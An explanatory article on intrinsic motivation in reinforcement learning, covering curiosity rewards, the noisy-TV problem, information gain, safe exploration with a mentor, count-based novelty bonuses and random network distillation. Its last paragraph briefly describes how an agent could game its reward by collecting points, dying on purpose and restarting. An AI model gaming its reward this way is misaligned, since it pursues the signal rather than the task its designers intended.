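# Intrinsic motivation and needs-based rewards in reinforcement learning: curiosity, novelty, competence and drives

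## Rewards, learning and the idea of intrinsic motivation

Intrinsic motivation, in psychology, means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Around 1991, researchers brought the idea into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves through trial and error. There the term covers rewards that a learning program (the *agent*) receives for meeting something new or surprising, or for getting better at something, whether or not this helps with its task. Related work gives agents counterparts of hunger or the need for safety or company. Both approaches change the rule that produces the rewards and mostly leave the learning procedure alone.

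### A robot in a corridor

A robot starts in cell 1 of a ten-cell corridor, with a charging station in cell 10. The robot's *state* is the cell it is in. At each step it takes one of two *actions*, left or right. A *reward function* then gives it a reward of 1 for the move that brings it into cell 10 and 0 for every other move. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. "Go right everywhere" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". An *episode* is one run, which starts in cell 1 and ends when the robot reaches the charger or time runs out.

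The agent learns to increase the long-run total of its rewards (the *return*), in which later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, does the shrinking:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present move, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes fifteen steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes seventeen, so the shorter route is worth more. With γ = 0, only the reward for the present move counts, and a robot in cell 1 has no reason to prefer right to left.

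The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. If γ is 0.9 and the robot always goes right, cell 9 has a value of 1, cell 8 a value of 0.9, cell 7 a value of 0.81, and cell 1 a value of about 0.43, even though moving right from any of cells 1 to 8 earns no immediate reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains more generally that a state can have a low immediate reward and a high value if states with high rewards usually follow it.

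Many learning algorithms estimate these values. If the robot reaches the charger by chance, it raises its estimate for cell 9. The next time it steps from cell 8 to cell 9, its forecast of the return rises, and that rise serves as a reward for the step. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, compares this with secondary reinforcement in animals, where a neutral stimulus that regularly comes before food becomes rewarding itself. Credit spreads back from the charger cell by cell in this way, but the process can start only from a reward the robot has received.

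### When rewards are rare

A robot that tosses a coin at every step in this corridor can reach cell 10 by luck, in ninety steps on average. The task is much harder if each cell has one correct action and the wrong one ends the episode. The robot then needs nine correct guesses in a row, which happens on average once in 512 episodes. All other episodes give zero reward, so they provide no reason to prefer one action to another. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) analyses a chain of this kind, shows that the number of episodes before the first reward grows exponentially with the chain's length, and compares it to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game notorious among researchers for the same problem.

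*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses a similar puzzle, a grid of N by N cells with a chest at the far end. An agent that moves at random needs 2^N episodes on average before it sees what is in the chest. For N = 50 that is about 10^15 episodes (the paper's "quintillion" is a thousand times too high, but this doesn't affect the argument). Researchers still test agents on this grid. In the version described in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), the action that leads towards the chest differs from cell to cell, so an agent cannot get there by repeating one action. The customary way of exploring, which is to follow one's current estimates and occasionally make a random move, doesn't help much either. According to *EUBRL* (2025), such strategies may need exponentially many episodes before they learn anything meaningful.

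A small reward nearby can hinder learning as much as having no reward. RiverSwim, another test in *Space-sampled Value Decay*, is a chain of six states in a river that flows to the left. Going left in the first state earns 5, going right in the last state earns 10,000, and the states in between give no reward. An agent that stays in the first state and keeps going left collects 1,000 in a 200-step episode, and nothing in its experience indicates that it could earn more.

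These agents have no reason to try actions they have not yet tried. Suppose a robot in the unforgiving version of the corridor remembers its moves and prefers untried ones to known failures. It will guess wrong at about half of the nine forks, so it will lose four or five episodes before reaching the charger, compared with the 512 episodes the coin-tosser needs.

### Adding a second reward

The simplest way to supply such a reason is to add a term to the reward function:

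total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

*Extrinsic reward* is reward for progress on a task set from outside, here reaching the charger. *Intrinsic reward* is reward computed from the agent's own experience, for instance 1 for every move that the robot has never made before. The number β fixes how much the intrinsic part counts. With β = 0.1 each untried move earns 0.1, and the robot has something to learn from on its first step. The learning algorithm stays as it was, because, as Barto puts it, the algorithm does not "care" where the reward signal comes from. (The choice of β is a problem of its own: if it is too large, the robot collects untried moves and neglects the charger.)

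The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) weights the intrinsic reward by λ and the extrinsic reward by 1 − λ in the sum. For any λ below 1, this is equivalent to adding the intrinsic reward, weighted by β = λ/(1 − λ), to the extrinsic reward, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. For example, λ = 0.2 is equivalent to β = 0.25.

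Quadros, Silva and Alves (2025), in *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, tested the sum of task and intrinsic rewards on DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. Only reaching the green square earns a task reward. A standard agent failed to learn the task. With an added intrinsic reward for surprising states, one run out of three reached average rewards above 0.6, another reached between 0.2 and 0.4, and the third stayed near zero throughout. The paper also reports that a further bonus, computed by a language model, improves on this, but that is hard to conclude from three runs of each kind, especially since the best single run did not use the language model. The runs do support the more modest claim that an intrinsic reward can sometimes get learning started where the task's own reward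 could not.

### Where the idea came from

Clark Hull, whose theory of learning dominated American experimental psychology in the 1940s, traced all behaviour to bodily needs. In his theory, a lack of food or water produces a *drive*, which makes the animal act. Whatever reduces the drive is rewarding, so the animal learns to repeat the behaviour that led to it. Anything else an animal works for has become rewarding by being associated with drive reduction. Hull's theory is easy to express as a reward function (the mathematics is in the section on bodily drives), and engineers still use it, although Barto notes that experiments have failed to support many of its elements.

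Hull's theory had trouble explaining why animals did things for no bodily benefit. Rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places, and under some conditions hungry rats explored an unfamiliar space before eating. In 1950 Harry Harlow and his colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle made of latches. The monkeys worked at it for many hours and learned to open it without error, though they received no food or water for doing so. According to Barto, most psychologists did not accept the defence that exploring and handling things had become rewarding by association because they had often led to food. He gives two reasons. First, children explore very soon after birth, before there has been time for much association. Second, a reward learned by association fades unless the original reward keeps renewing it, but exploring stays appealing without that renewal.

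Harlow added a "manipulation drive" to the list, and others proposed drives to explore or to be active. Robert White objected in 1959 that these were not really drives. He pointed out that an animal that isn't exploring has no bodily deficit, that exploration has no natural end point comparable to a full stomach, and that an animal seeking out novelty increases the supposed drive when its behaviour should reduce it. White grouped exploration, manipulation and play under *competence*, the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings, and argued that animals have a built-in urge towards it that they act on when no bodily need is urgent. He accepted Hull's account of hunger but thought it left out this kind of motivation.

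Daniel Berlyne proposed that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity make an animal curious about a thing. He called these properties *collative* because each depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the animal sees and what it expected to see. He also held that moderate novelty is the most attractive, since too little is boring and too much is unpleasant. In a 1957 experiment that fits this view well, William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. The vertical stripes were more complex because they flicker past a running rat, while horizontal stripes hardly change. Rats that first preferred the simpler loop later spent most of their time in the more complex one, and the opposite shift was rare. When the experimenters paired horizontal stripes with plain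 walls, which made the stripes the more complex option, the rats moved towards the stripes.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed the account that most psychologists now cite. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define intrinsic motivation as doing an activity for its inherent satisfactions "rather than for some separable consequence". They trace it to three innate psychological needs, which Deci and Ryan (2000) describe in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*: *competence*, much in White's sense; *autonomy*, the experience of acting from one's own will; and *relatedness*, feeling close to others, caring for them and being cared for. They count something as a need only if people cannot do well without it.

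Two features of this theory fit badly with the sum of rewards. The first is that rewarding people for an interesting task can make them less inclined to do it afterwards. In a typical experiment, people work on an interesting puzzle, some of them for a reward, and the experimenter then leaves them alone with the puzzle and a few distractions. Those who received the reward tend to spend less of this free time on the puzzle than the others. Deci and Ryan cite a meta-analysis of 128 studies, which they co-wrote, in which tangible rewards that depended on doing the task had this effect. Behaviourists had concluded from an earlier meta-analysis that the effect was largely a myth. The formula cannot produce this effect, because adding an extrinsic reward does not change the intrinsic reward for a given experience.

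Deci and Ryan's needs also differ from reward terms in how they affect behaviour. In their account, a man absorbed in playing the piano is not playing in order to feel competent, even though he would stop enjoying it if he felt incompetent. An agent with a reward term for competence, by contrast, learns to increase that term. Deci and Ryan grant that the strength of the needs probably varies between people, but they pay this little attention because they think it more fruitful to study how far a person's circumstances satisfy the needs. David McClelland and others instead predicted behaviour from individual differences in motives such as achievement and power. A designer who builds several agents with the same needs but different weights is following McClelland more than Deci and Ryan.

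### Why "intrinsic" cannot mean "internal"

Anyone implementing these theories in code must first decide what counts as intrinsic, and the psychological accounts are of limited help. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) reviewed them from the standpoint of reinforcement learning in *What is intrinsic motivation?* and judged them "not operational and even sometimes inconsistent".

*Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills* (Barto, Singh and Chentanez, 2004) showed that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards can't be distinguished by whether they come from inside or outside the agent. The standard diagram of reinforcement learning shows the reward arriving from the environment, but the "agent" in the diagram is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from rewards. The "environment" is everything else, including the rest of the body and brain. A pat on the head, for example,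 is just a sensation until some process in the brain turns it into a reward signal. Barto and colleagues therefore split the environment in two. The external environment is the outside world, and the internal environment contains such things as blood sugar and memories, along with the process that computes the reward. In this view, "all reward is intrinsic", and what psychologists call extrinsic reward is the kind that outside events trigger directly. This also applies to the corridor robot, since some circuit or piece of code has to register the charger and output a 1.

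Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, use the example of a child doing homework to separate the internal/external distinction from the intrinsic/extrinsic one. If the child works to avoid punishment by the parents, the motive is external and extrinsic. If the child works because good marks will one day lead to a dream job, the motive is internal but still extrinsic, since the homework is a means to something else. The motive is intrinsic only if the child works because the problems are enjoyable.

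Oudeyer and Kaplan propose a criterion for machines, taken from Berlyne. A reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, whatever the information is about. Surprise qualifies because a program can measure how far an observation departs from a prediction regardless of whether the sensor reads temperature, colour or sound. A reward for keeping the battery full does not qualify, because the programmer has to know which sensor reads the battery and which readings are good. Hunger and its equivalent in a robot are therefore internal but not intrinsic. Many computational papers ignore this distinction and use "internal" and "intrinsic" as synonyms, as Oudeyer and Kaplan complain.

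Most researchers use a looser definition, in which extrinsic reward is tied to the task and intrinsic reward is tied to the agent's own experience rather than to any particular task. This covers the clear cases, but recent work with language models fits it poorly. In the DoorKey experiment, a language model rates from 0 to 10 how far a new state helps the agent towards its goal. Quadros and colleagues call that rating an intrinsic reward, though it is only about the task. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines intrinsic reward as reward that the learner assigns to its own experience, and then applies the term to rewards for putting an answer between the correct formatting tags. Neither reward fits Berlyne's standard well. The rating depends on how useful the state is for the task, and the formatting reward depends on whether the output matches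 a pattern the designer fixed in advance, not on how it compares with anything the model has met before or expected.

Barto came to think that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. In his evolutionary account, eating contributes to survival directly and almost at once, while play contributes through a long and uncertain chain of later benefits. Animals find both rewarding because both helped their ancestors leave offspring, and people call the activities with more indirect benefits intrinsically motivated. He still considers the psychologists' definition, doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable, "adequate for most purposes".

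## Curiosity as reward for surprise

The corridor robot received an intrinsic reward for moves it had never made, which works only if it can tell old moves from new ones. A robot with a camera almost never sees exactly the same image twice, so under that rule everything would count as new. One way around this is to reward surprise. The agent learns a model that predicts its next observation from its current observation and action, and its reward is the *prediction error*, the gap between the predicted and actual observations. Unfamiliar places usually produce large errors, so the agent goes there, and the model improves until those places no longer produce a reward.

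Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal methods for artificial curiosity. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, trace the reward for prediction error back to a paper he published in 1991. (In the same year he also proposed paying for improvement in prediction, or *learning progress*, which a later section covers.) The usual formula is

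reward = −log p(next observation | present observation, action)

where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. This quantity is the *surprisal*. With logarithms to base 2 it comes out in bits: an event to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and an event it was certain of has none. For predictions of quantities such as brightness, researchers mostly use the squared distance between prediction and observation instead.

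### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

An agent rewarded for errors in predicting every pixel of the next camera image, the obvious target, can get stuck watching irrelevant motion. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where every leaf will be, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves don't affect it. A good curiosity reward should ignore the leaves but respond to things the agent controls and to things outside its control that affect it, such as another driver's car.

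Their solution, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, has three parts that learn together while the agent acts. The *encoder*, a neural network, turns each observation s into a shorter list of numbers φ(s), called its *features*. In the experiments, an observation is four successive greyscale frames of 42 by 42 pixels, or 7,056 numbers, which the encoder reduces to 288.

The *inverse model* receives the features of two successive observations, φ(sₜ) and φ(sₜ₊₁), and predicts which action the agent took between them. Its prediction errors are used to train both the inverse model and the encoder, so the encoder learns to keep information that helps identify the action. If the whole view shifts to the right, the agent has turned left, so the positions of the walls are useful. Leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does, so training does not push the encoder to keep them.

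The *forward model* receives φ(sₜ) and the action, and predicts the next features, written φ̂(sₜ₊₁). The reward is its error:

intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The squared double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences, and η sets the scale. If there are only two features, and the forward model predicts 0.2 and 0.9 but the encoder produces 0.5 and 0.5, the differences are 0.3 and 0.4. Their squares add up to 0.25, and with η = 1 the reward is half of that, 0.125. The forward model learns from the same error, so the reward is smaller on the next visit. An encoder that gave every image the same features would make prediction trivial and the reward zero, but the inverse model prevents this because it could not infer the action from constant features.

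Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze in the video game Doom, where the only task reward was 1 for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps from the vest by the best route, a standard agent never found it and the curious agent always did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in two of three runs, while an agent whose curiosity was based on raw pixels never succeeded. They then repeated the 270-step task with white noise filling 40% of the image. The curious agent still achieved a perfect score, but the pixel-based agent did much worse than it had without the noise.

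Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. with no reward except curiosity. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying cut it off from parts of the game it had not seen. A pit 38% of the way through stopped it. Jumping the pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that always falls in gets no information about what lies beyond. Training with curiosity could also undo what the agent had learned. An agent trained on the first level covered an average distance of 319 on the third level, but only 98 after further training there. It could not get past a difficult spot and could already predict everything up to that point, so its reward fell almost to zero and its policy decayed. The researchers compare this to boredom.

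### Playing games for curiosity alone

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated-robot tasks, two-player Pong and two versions of a 3D maze. The agents received neither the game's reward nor the signal that an episode had ended, because that signal can reveal information about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, an agent rewarded only for each step it stays alive scores well. Without the signal, dying just returned the agent to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they had seen the start so often that they could predict it, and predictable states earned little reward.

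The study compared four sets of features for the forward model to predict: raw pixels, the inverse-model features of Pathak and colleagues, features from a network trained to compress images, and features from an encoder with fixed random weights. Pixels did badly everywhere. Agents with inverse-model features scored more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Inverse-model features beat random ones in only 55% of the games, so learning the features added little in Atari. Learning seemed to matter more for transfer to new settings. In Mario, both kinds of agent transferred their skills to a similar-looking level, but only the agent with inverse-model features did so when the colours changed from day to night.

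A curious agent discovered 11 levels of Mario when 2,048 copies of the game ran in parallel instead of 128. Two curious agents playing Pong learned to keep the ball in play so long that the game software broke down.

Outscoring a random player takes little skill, and in some games the curious agent scored lower than one. Burda and colleagues also point out that game designers lead players from one new sight to the next, so seeking new sights in a well-designed game often leads to winning. In Breakout, for example, breaking bricks earns points and also makes the pattern of bricks harder to predict. The scores are therefore weak evidence that curiosity would produce useful behaviour in environments not designed for players.

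Adding a curiosity reward also helped when the task reward was rare. In the maze, an agent with only the task reward never found the goal, while one with both rewards usually learned to reach it every time. Adding curiosity with β = 0.01 improved the score in four of five Atari games with rare rewards.

### The noisy television

Suppose a wall in an unexplored room has one of eight pictures on it, and the agent's model gives each a probability of 1/8. The first look has a surprisal of 3 bits, which the agent receives as reward. As the model learns, it gives the right picture a higher probability, and the reward for another look falls to 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 and about 0.014 bits at 99%. In the next room, a television shows one of the same eight pictures, drawn at random at every step. Even a perfect model can only give each picture a probability of 1/8, so the reward stays at 3 bits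 per look however long the agent watches.

With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the television forever has a return of 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300 bits. Even with β = 0.01, this adds 3 to the total return. An agent one step from a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode would therefore get a higher return by continuing to watch.

Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*. Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though with enough training some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. Inverse-model features did not prevent the slowdown. In the white-noise test of Pathak and colleagues, the noise appeared whatever the agent did, but here the agent's action changed the picture. The action could therefore be inferred from a new picture, so training the encoder to predict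 actions probably favored keeping information about the picture.

Prediction error can also persist in an environment that isn't random, either because the model is too simple to learn a regular process or because the agent cannot observe the process's causes.

### Paying for information instead of error

Elmoznino and colleagues prove that the expected surprisal splits into two parts:

E[−log p(sₜ | hₜ)] = I(sₜ; θ | hₜ) + H(sₜ | hₜ, θ)

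Here hₜ is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and θ stands for the unknown facts about how the environment works, such as which picture is on the wall. The term I is the expected *information gain*, the amount that the next observation will reveal about θ on average. The term H is the *entropy*, the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew θ. For the first look at the wall the sum is 3 + 0, and for the television it is 0 + 3. A reward for surprise cannot distinguish the two, but a reward for information gain alone can:

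reward = KL( p(θ | hₜ, sₜ) ‖ p(θ | hₜ) )

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much the observation changes the agent's beliefs. It is the average of log₂(new probability / old probability), weighted by the new probabilities. The first look at the wall raises the probability of the right picture from 1/8 to 1, so the reward is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Later looks give no reward, and neither does the television once the agent knows that its pictures are random.

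The drawback is that the agent needs a probability for every way its world might work and must update all of them after each observation, which is impossible for anything as complicated as a robot with a camera. Researchers use approximations instead. One of these, VIME, scored 46% on average in the Doom maze when starting 270 steps from the goal, compared with 100% for the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. The comparison is rough, because the two agents used different learning algorithms and Pathak and colleagues took the VIME figure from another paper.

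*Disagreement* is a simpler substitute. The designer trains several forward models on the same experience, each from different random starting weights, and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. Suppose four models predict the brightness of one pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. In a room they have never seen, they might predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reward is the variance of these predictions, 0.05. After training, they all predict the true brightness and the reward is zero. For a television pixel that is black or white at random, all four eventually predict 0.5. Each prediction is always wrong by 0.5, but the variance is zero, so the agent gets no reward for watching. This method requires training four models instead of one, and the television still gives reward until their predictions converge. Models with the same design and data may also make the same mistakes,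 in which case the agent gets no reward for visiting places that would reveal those mistakes.

Other remedies change what the reward measures. A learning-progress reward is given only while the agent's predictions improve. Random network distillation, which the next section explains, has the agent predict something that contains no randomness.

Elmoznino and colleagues propose paying for an observation according to how much it helps to predict what comes later. They use a sequence model, the type of network behind language models, which has learned in advance from many environments and can predict a new one without further training. The model predicts the rest of the episode twice, once with the observation sₜ in its input and once with that observation masked:

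reward = Σ [ log p(sₖ | history) − log p(sₖ | history without sₜ) ], summed over all later steps k

A random picture doesn't help to predict the next one, so the agent gets no reward from the television. It does get a reward from a television that shows each random picture twice, because the first showing makes the second predictable, even though the agent learns nothing lasting about its world. The table lists the average reward per step, in bits, for an ideal learner that already knows how both televisions work and looks at the wall more than once.

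| What the agent looks at | Surprisal | Information gain | Reward of Elmoznino and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture on the wall, first look | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Picture on the wall, later looks | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Television with a new random picture every step | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Television that shows each random picture twice | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The same paper proves that some error of this kind is unavoidable, because no reward computed from a finite number of such predictions equals the information gain in every environment. The bias disappears where the result of an action does not depend on the current state, as when a scientist chooses which independent experiment to run next. The method also needs a model that has already learned from environments of the same kind, which an agent in a new kind of environment would not have.

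### Curious robots that learn commands

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (Tinker, Doya and Tani, 2025) uses a reward that is related to information gain but takes less computation. The robot's model keeps a compressed estimate of the present situation, and the curiosity reward is the KL divergence between this estimate after an observation and before it. Information gain measures updates to beliefs about how the world works, whereas this reward measures updates to beliefs about its current state, which a random picture can change every time it appears. A 2024 paper by the same three researchers presents this kind of reward as a way to explore without being harmed by noise, but the formula for information gain does not guarantee that protection.

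The study, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), used a simulated robot with two wheels, a jointed arm, touch sensors and a camera of 16 by 16 pixels. In each episode, the robot faced two objects and had 30 steps to carry out a command such as "push red cone". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. The robot trained on 60 of them, and the researchers tested it on the other 120. Its reward combined a reward for obeying the command, the curiosity reward and a bonus for varied movement. A second voice named whatever the robot had just achieved, even if it didn't match the command.

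After 60,000 rounds of training, ten robots with curiosity about all their senses, including this second voice, carried out an average of 85.1% of the commands they had not been trained on, compared with 41% for robots without curiosity. According to OIST's *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), curiosity helped most with complex tasks such as pushing, where the robot has to identify the object, reach it and then push it the right way.

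When Tinker and colleagues trained the robots without curiosity for twice as long, the robots reached 80.8%, so curiosity sped up learning but was not necessary for it. The reward for unexpected sentences may explain part of the gain, since it rewarded the robot for doing things it had not been told to do and hearing their names. The variety of commands also mattered, since curious robots that trained on a third of a 48-command vocabulary carried out only 29% of the untrained commands.

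Halfway through training, the robots often knocked objects over, although no command required it. OIST's release *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* describes this as play-like. The experiment supports the claim that the robots could combine familiar words in new ways, which is narrower than the release's claim of "what appears to be a genuine understanding of language". Tani cautions in the release that the robots do not think like children. Unlike infants, according to the paper, they start without earlier experience of moving about or help from a caregiver.

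### When exploring can be fatal

An agent that seeks out unfamiliar places will sometimes find dangerous ones. In the games Burda and colleagues used, dying returned the agent to a familiar screen, so agents rewarded for surprise learned to avoid dying. A real robot can't learn to avoid cliffs this way, because the first fall would destroy it.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that for some agents this is not just a matter of chance. Their theorem covers *strongly asymptotically optimal* agents. For these agents, the gap between the best return available from the agent's present position and the return of its own policy shrinks to zero, with probability 1, in every environment that a computer could simulate. This standard is modest, because an agent stuck in a trap still meets it if it can do no better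 there.

Under the theorem, any event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible, meaning that the agent eventually stops having recognisable opportunities to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent is either destroyed or eventually loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost this ability *incapacitated*, because they reason that anything able to act freely in the real world could find a way to destroy itself.

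To illustrate the proof, suppose the agent has pressed a button a thousand times and nothing good has happened. A computer could simulate a world that is identical up to this point but in which the next press brings the highest possible reward forever. An agent that never pressed again would fail in that world, so an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every environment has to press again. The same argument applies after each further press. If each press has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival is at most 37% after 100 presses and about 0.004% after 1,000, and it goes to zero as the presses continue.

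The theorem assumes that the real environment has no "heaven", a course of action that brings the agent ever closer to permanently receiving the maximum reward. An agent that found one could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues show that the theorem's conclusion also holds for the existing asymptotically optimal agents without this assumption. These include Inq, which they introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) and which is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Information gain solves the television problem but does not protect the agent from this outcome. For agents that need to be optimal only on average over time, a slightly weaker theorem holds: destruction either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

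The theorem does not apply to the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which has no such guarantee of optimality and can leave an agent with no incentive to keep trying a button. The theorem also does not specify when the harm would occur. It does imply that an agent exploring a dangerous world by itself cannot be guaranteed to end up behaving optimally in every environment and also stay safe and capable. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this conflict by assuming that an agent can always get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent.

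An agent can also avoid the risks of exploration by giving up the guarantee that it will eventually find the best behaviour. Cohen and colleagues describe a choice between an action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and another that gives 0 at first but might switch to 1 at some unknown time. With the starting beliefs and discount factor in their example, an agent that tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets nothing should believe there is less than a 1% chance that it will ever give a reward. Trying it again is then worth at most 0.455, less than the certain 0.5, so an agent that maximises its expected return stops exploring, even though it may miss a better reward.

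Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action it believes to be best. They prove that the probability of handing over goes to zero and that Mentee does at least as well as the mentor in the long run. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid with traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps and outperformed both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's safety depends on a mentor who avoids disasters. The proof also covers only exploration, so Mentee can still destroy itself by taking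 an action it wrongly believes to be good.

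## Novelty as reward for rarely visited states

A curious agent earns its reward where its predictions fail. A *novelty bonus* pays the agent for going to states it has rarely visited, however well it can predict them. The simplest version counts visits:

novelty bonus = β / √N(s)

Here N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, including the present visit, and β sets the size of the bonus. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) takes the formula from 2008 work by Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman, who counted each action in each state separately. The formula uses a square root because, when an agent averages its experiences of a state, its uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Halving the error of the average therefore takes four times as many visits.

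### Counting visits in a five-room maze

Suppose a maze has five rooms in a row, A to E, and the agent has spent most of its time near the start. With β = 1, the next visit to each room is worth:

| Room | Visits so far | Bonus for the next visit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.10 |
| B | 25 | 0.20 |
| C | 4 | 0.45 |
| D | 1 | 0.71 |
| E | 0 | 1.00 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that walks from A straight to E collects a return of about 1.9 in four moves. Going back and forth between A and B for four moves gives about 0.5, so the agent heads for E. Each visit to E then lowers its bonus. Once the agent has visited each room 10,000 times, all five bonuses are down to 0.01, and the agent follows any reward from the task itself.

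A bonus that shrinks faster, such as β/N, would fade too soon to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. Bellemare and colleagues cite a 2009 proof of this by Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng.

### Pseudo-counts

If the agent sees through a camera, almost no image repeats, so almost every step would earn the full bonus, and standing in room A would earn as much reward as walking to room E.

Bellemare and colleagues replace the count with an estimate from a *density model*, a program that learns how probable each image is. Let ρ be the probability the model gives an image before learning from it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. If the model simply counted, and had seen the image N̂ times among n̂ images, these would be ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1). Solving the two equations gives the *pseudo-count*:

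N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For an image that has appeared twice among nine, ρ is 2/9, ρ′ is 3/10, and the formula gives 2. It also works for images that have never appeared before. An image whose probability rises from 1% to 1.01% has a pseudo-count of about 99, because the model had little left to learn from it. A view of room A in slightly different light therefore counts as familiar. If the probability rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, the pseudo-count is about 0.1.

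*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) explains that the density model must never assign an image a lower probability after learning from it, and that it must learn more slowly as it gathers experience.

Bellemare and colleagues checked their pseudo-counts on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The images differed at each crossing because the cars were in different places. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, then grew roughly in proportion to the true number of crossings while staying well below it. They also proved that the density model's information gain from an image, described in the previous section, is never more than 1/√N̂, so a bonus of that size leads to at least as much exploration as a reward for information gain.

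The best-known test of the bonus was Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Within 50 million frames of play, an agent with the bonus learned to pass through 15 of the rooms, and one run reached 6,600 points.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a simpler measure of familiarity that needs no density model. They used two neural networks. The *target* network has random weights that never change, and it turns each image x into a list of numbers f(x). These numbers mean nothing in particular. The *predictor* network learns to produce the same numbers, f̂(x), from the images the agent meets. The reward is the predictor's error:

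intrinsic reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Suppose the target turns the view of room E into 0.3 and 0.8. A predictor that has never trained on this room might output 0.5 and 0.2, which gives a reward of 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40. After some visits it might output 0.3 and 0.7, and the reward falls to 0.01.

The predictor is trained to match the target's output for a given image, not to predict what happens next. Because that output is always the same for the same image, randomness in the environment cannot keep the error high for images the agent has encountered often.

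If the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly for all images, including those it had never seen, there would be no reward for new places. To test whether this happens, Burda and colleagues trained the predictor on handwritten digits, mostly zeros plus a varying number of examples of another digit. The more examples of the other digit it had trained on, the smaller its error on new examples of that digit, so the error did track familiarity.

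On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored 8,152 on average, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. In one longer run, the agent visited all 24 rooms and finished the level once. Even without the game's own reward, agents consistently found more than half of the rooms.

Part of this success came from how the agent combined its two rewards. It estimated the returns from novelty and from game points separately, and its novelty return included novelty found after a "game over". Otherwise the agent would lose all future novelty by dying, and it would avoid difficult jumps that might lead to new rooms. The return from points had to end at "game over", because an agent could otherwise collect an early reward, die on purpose and start again.

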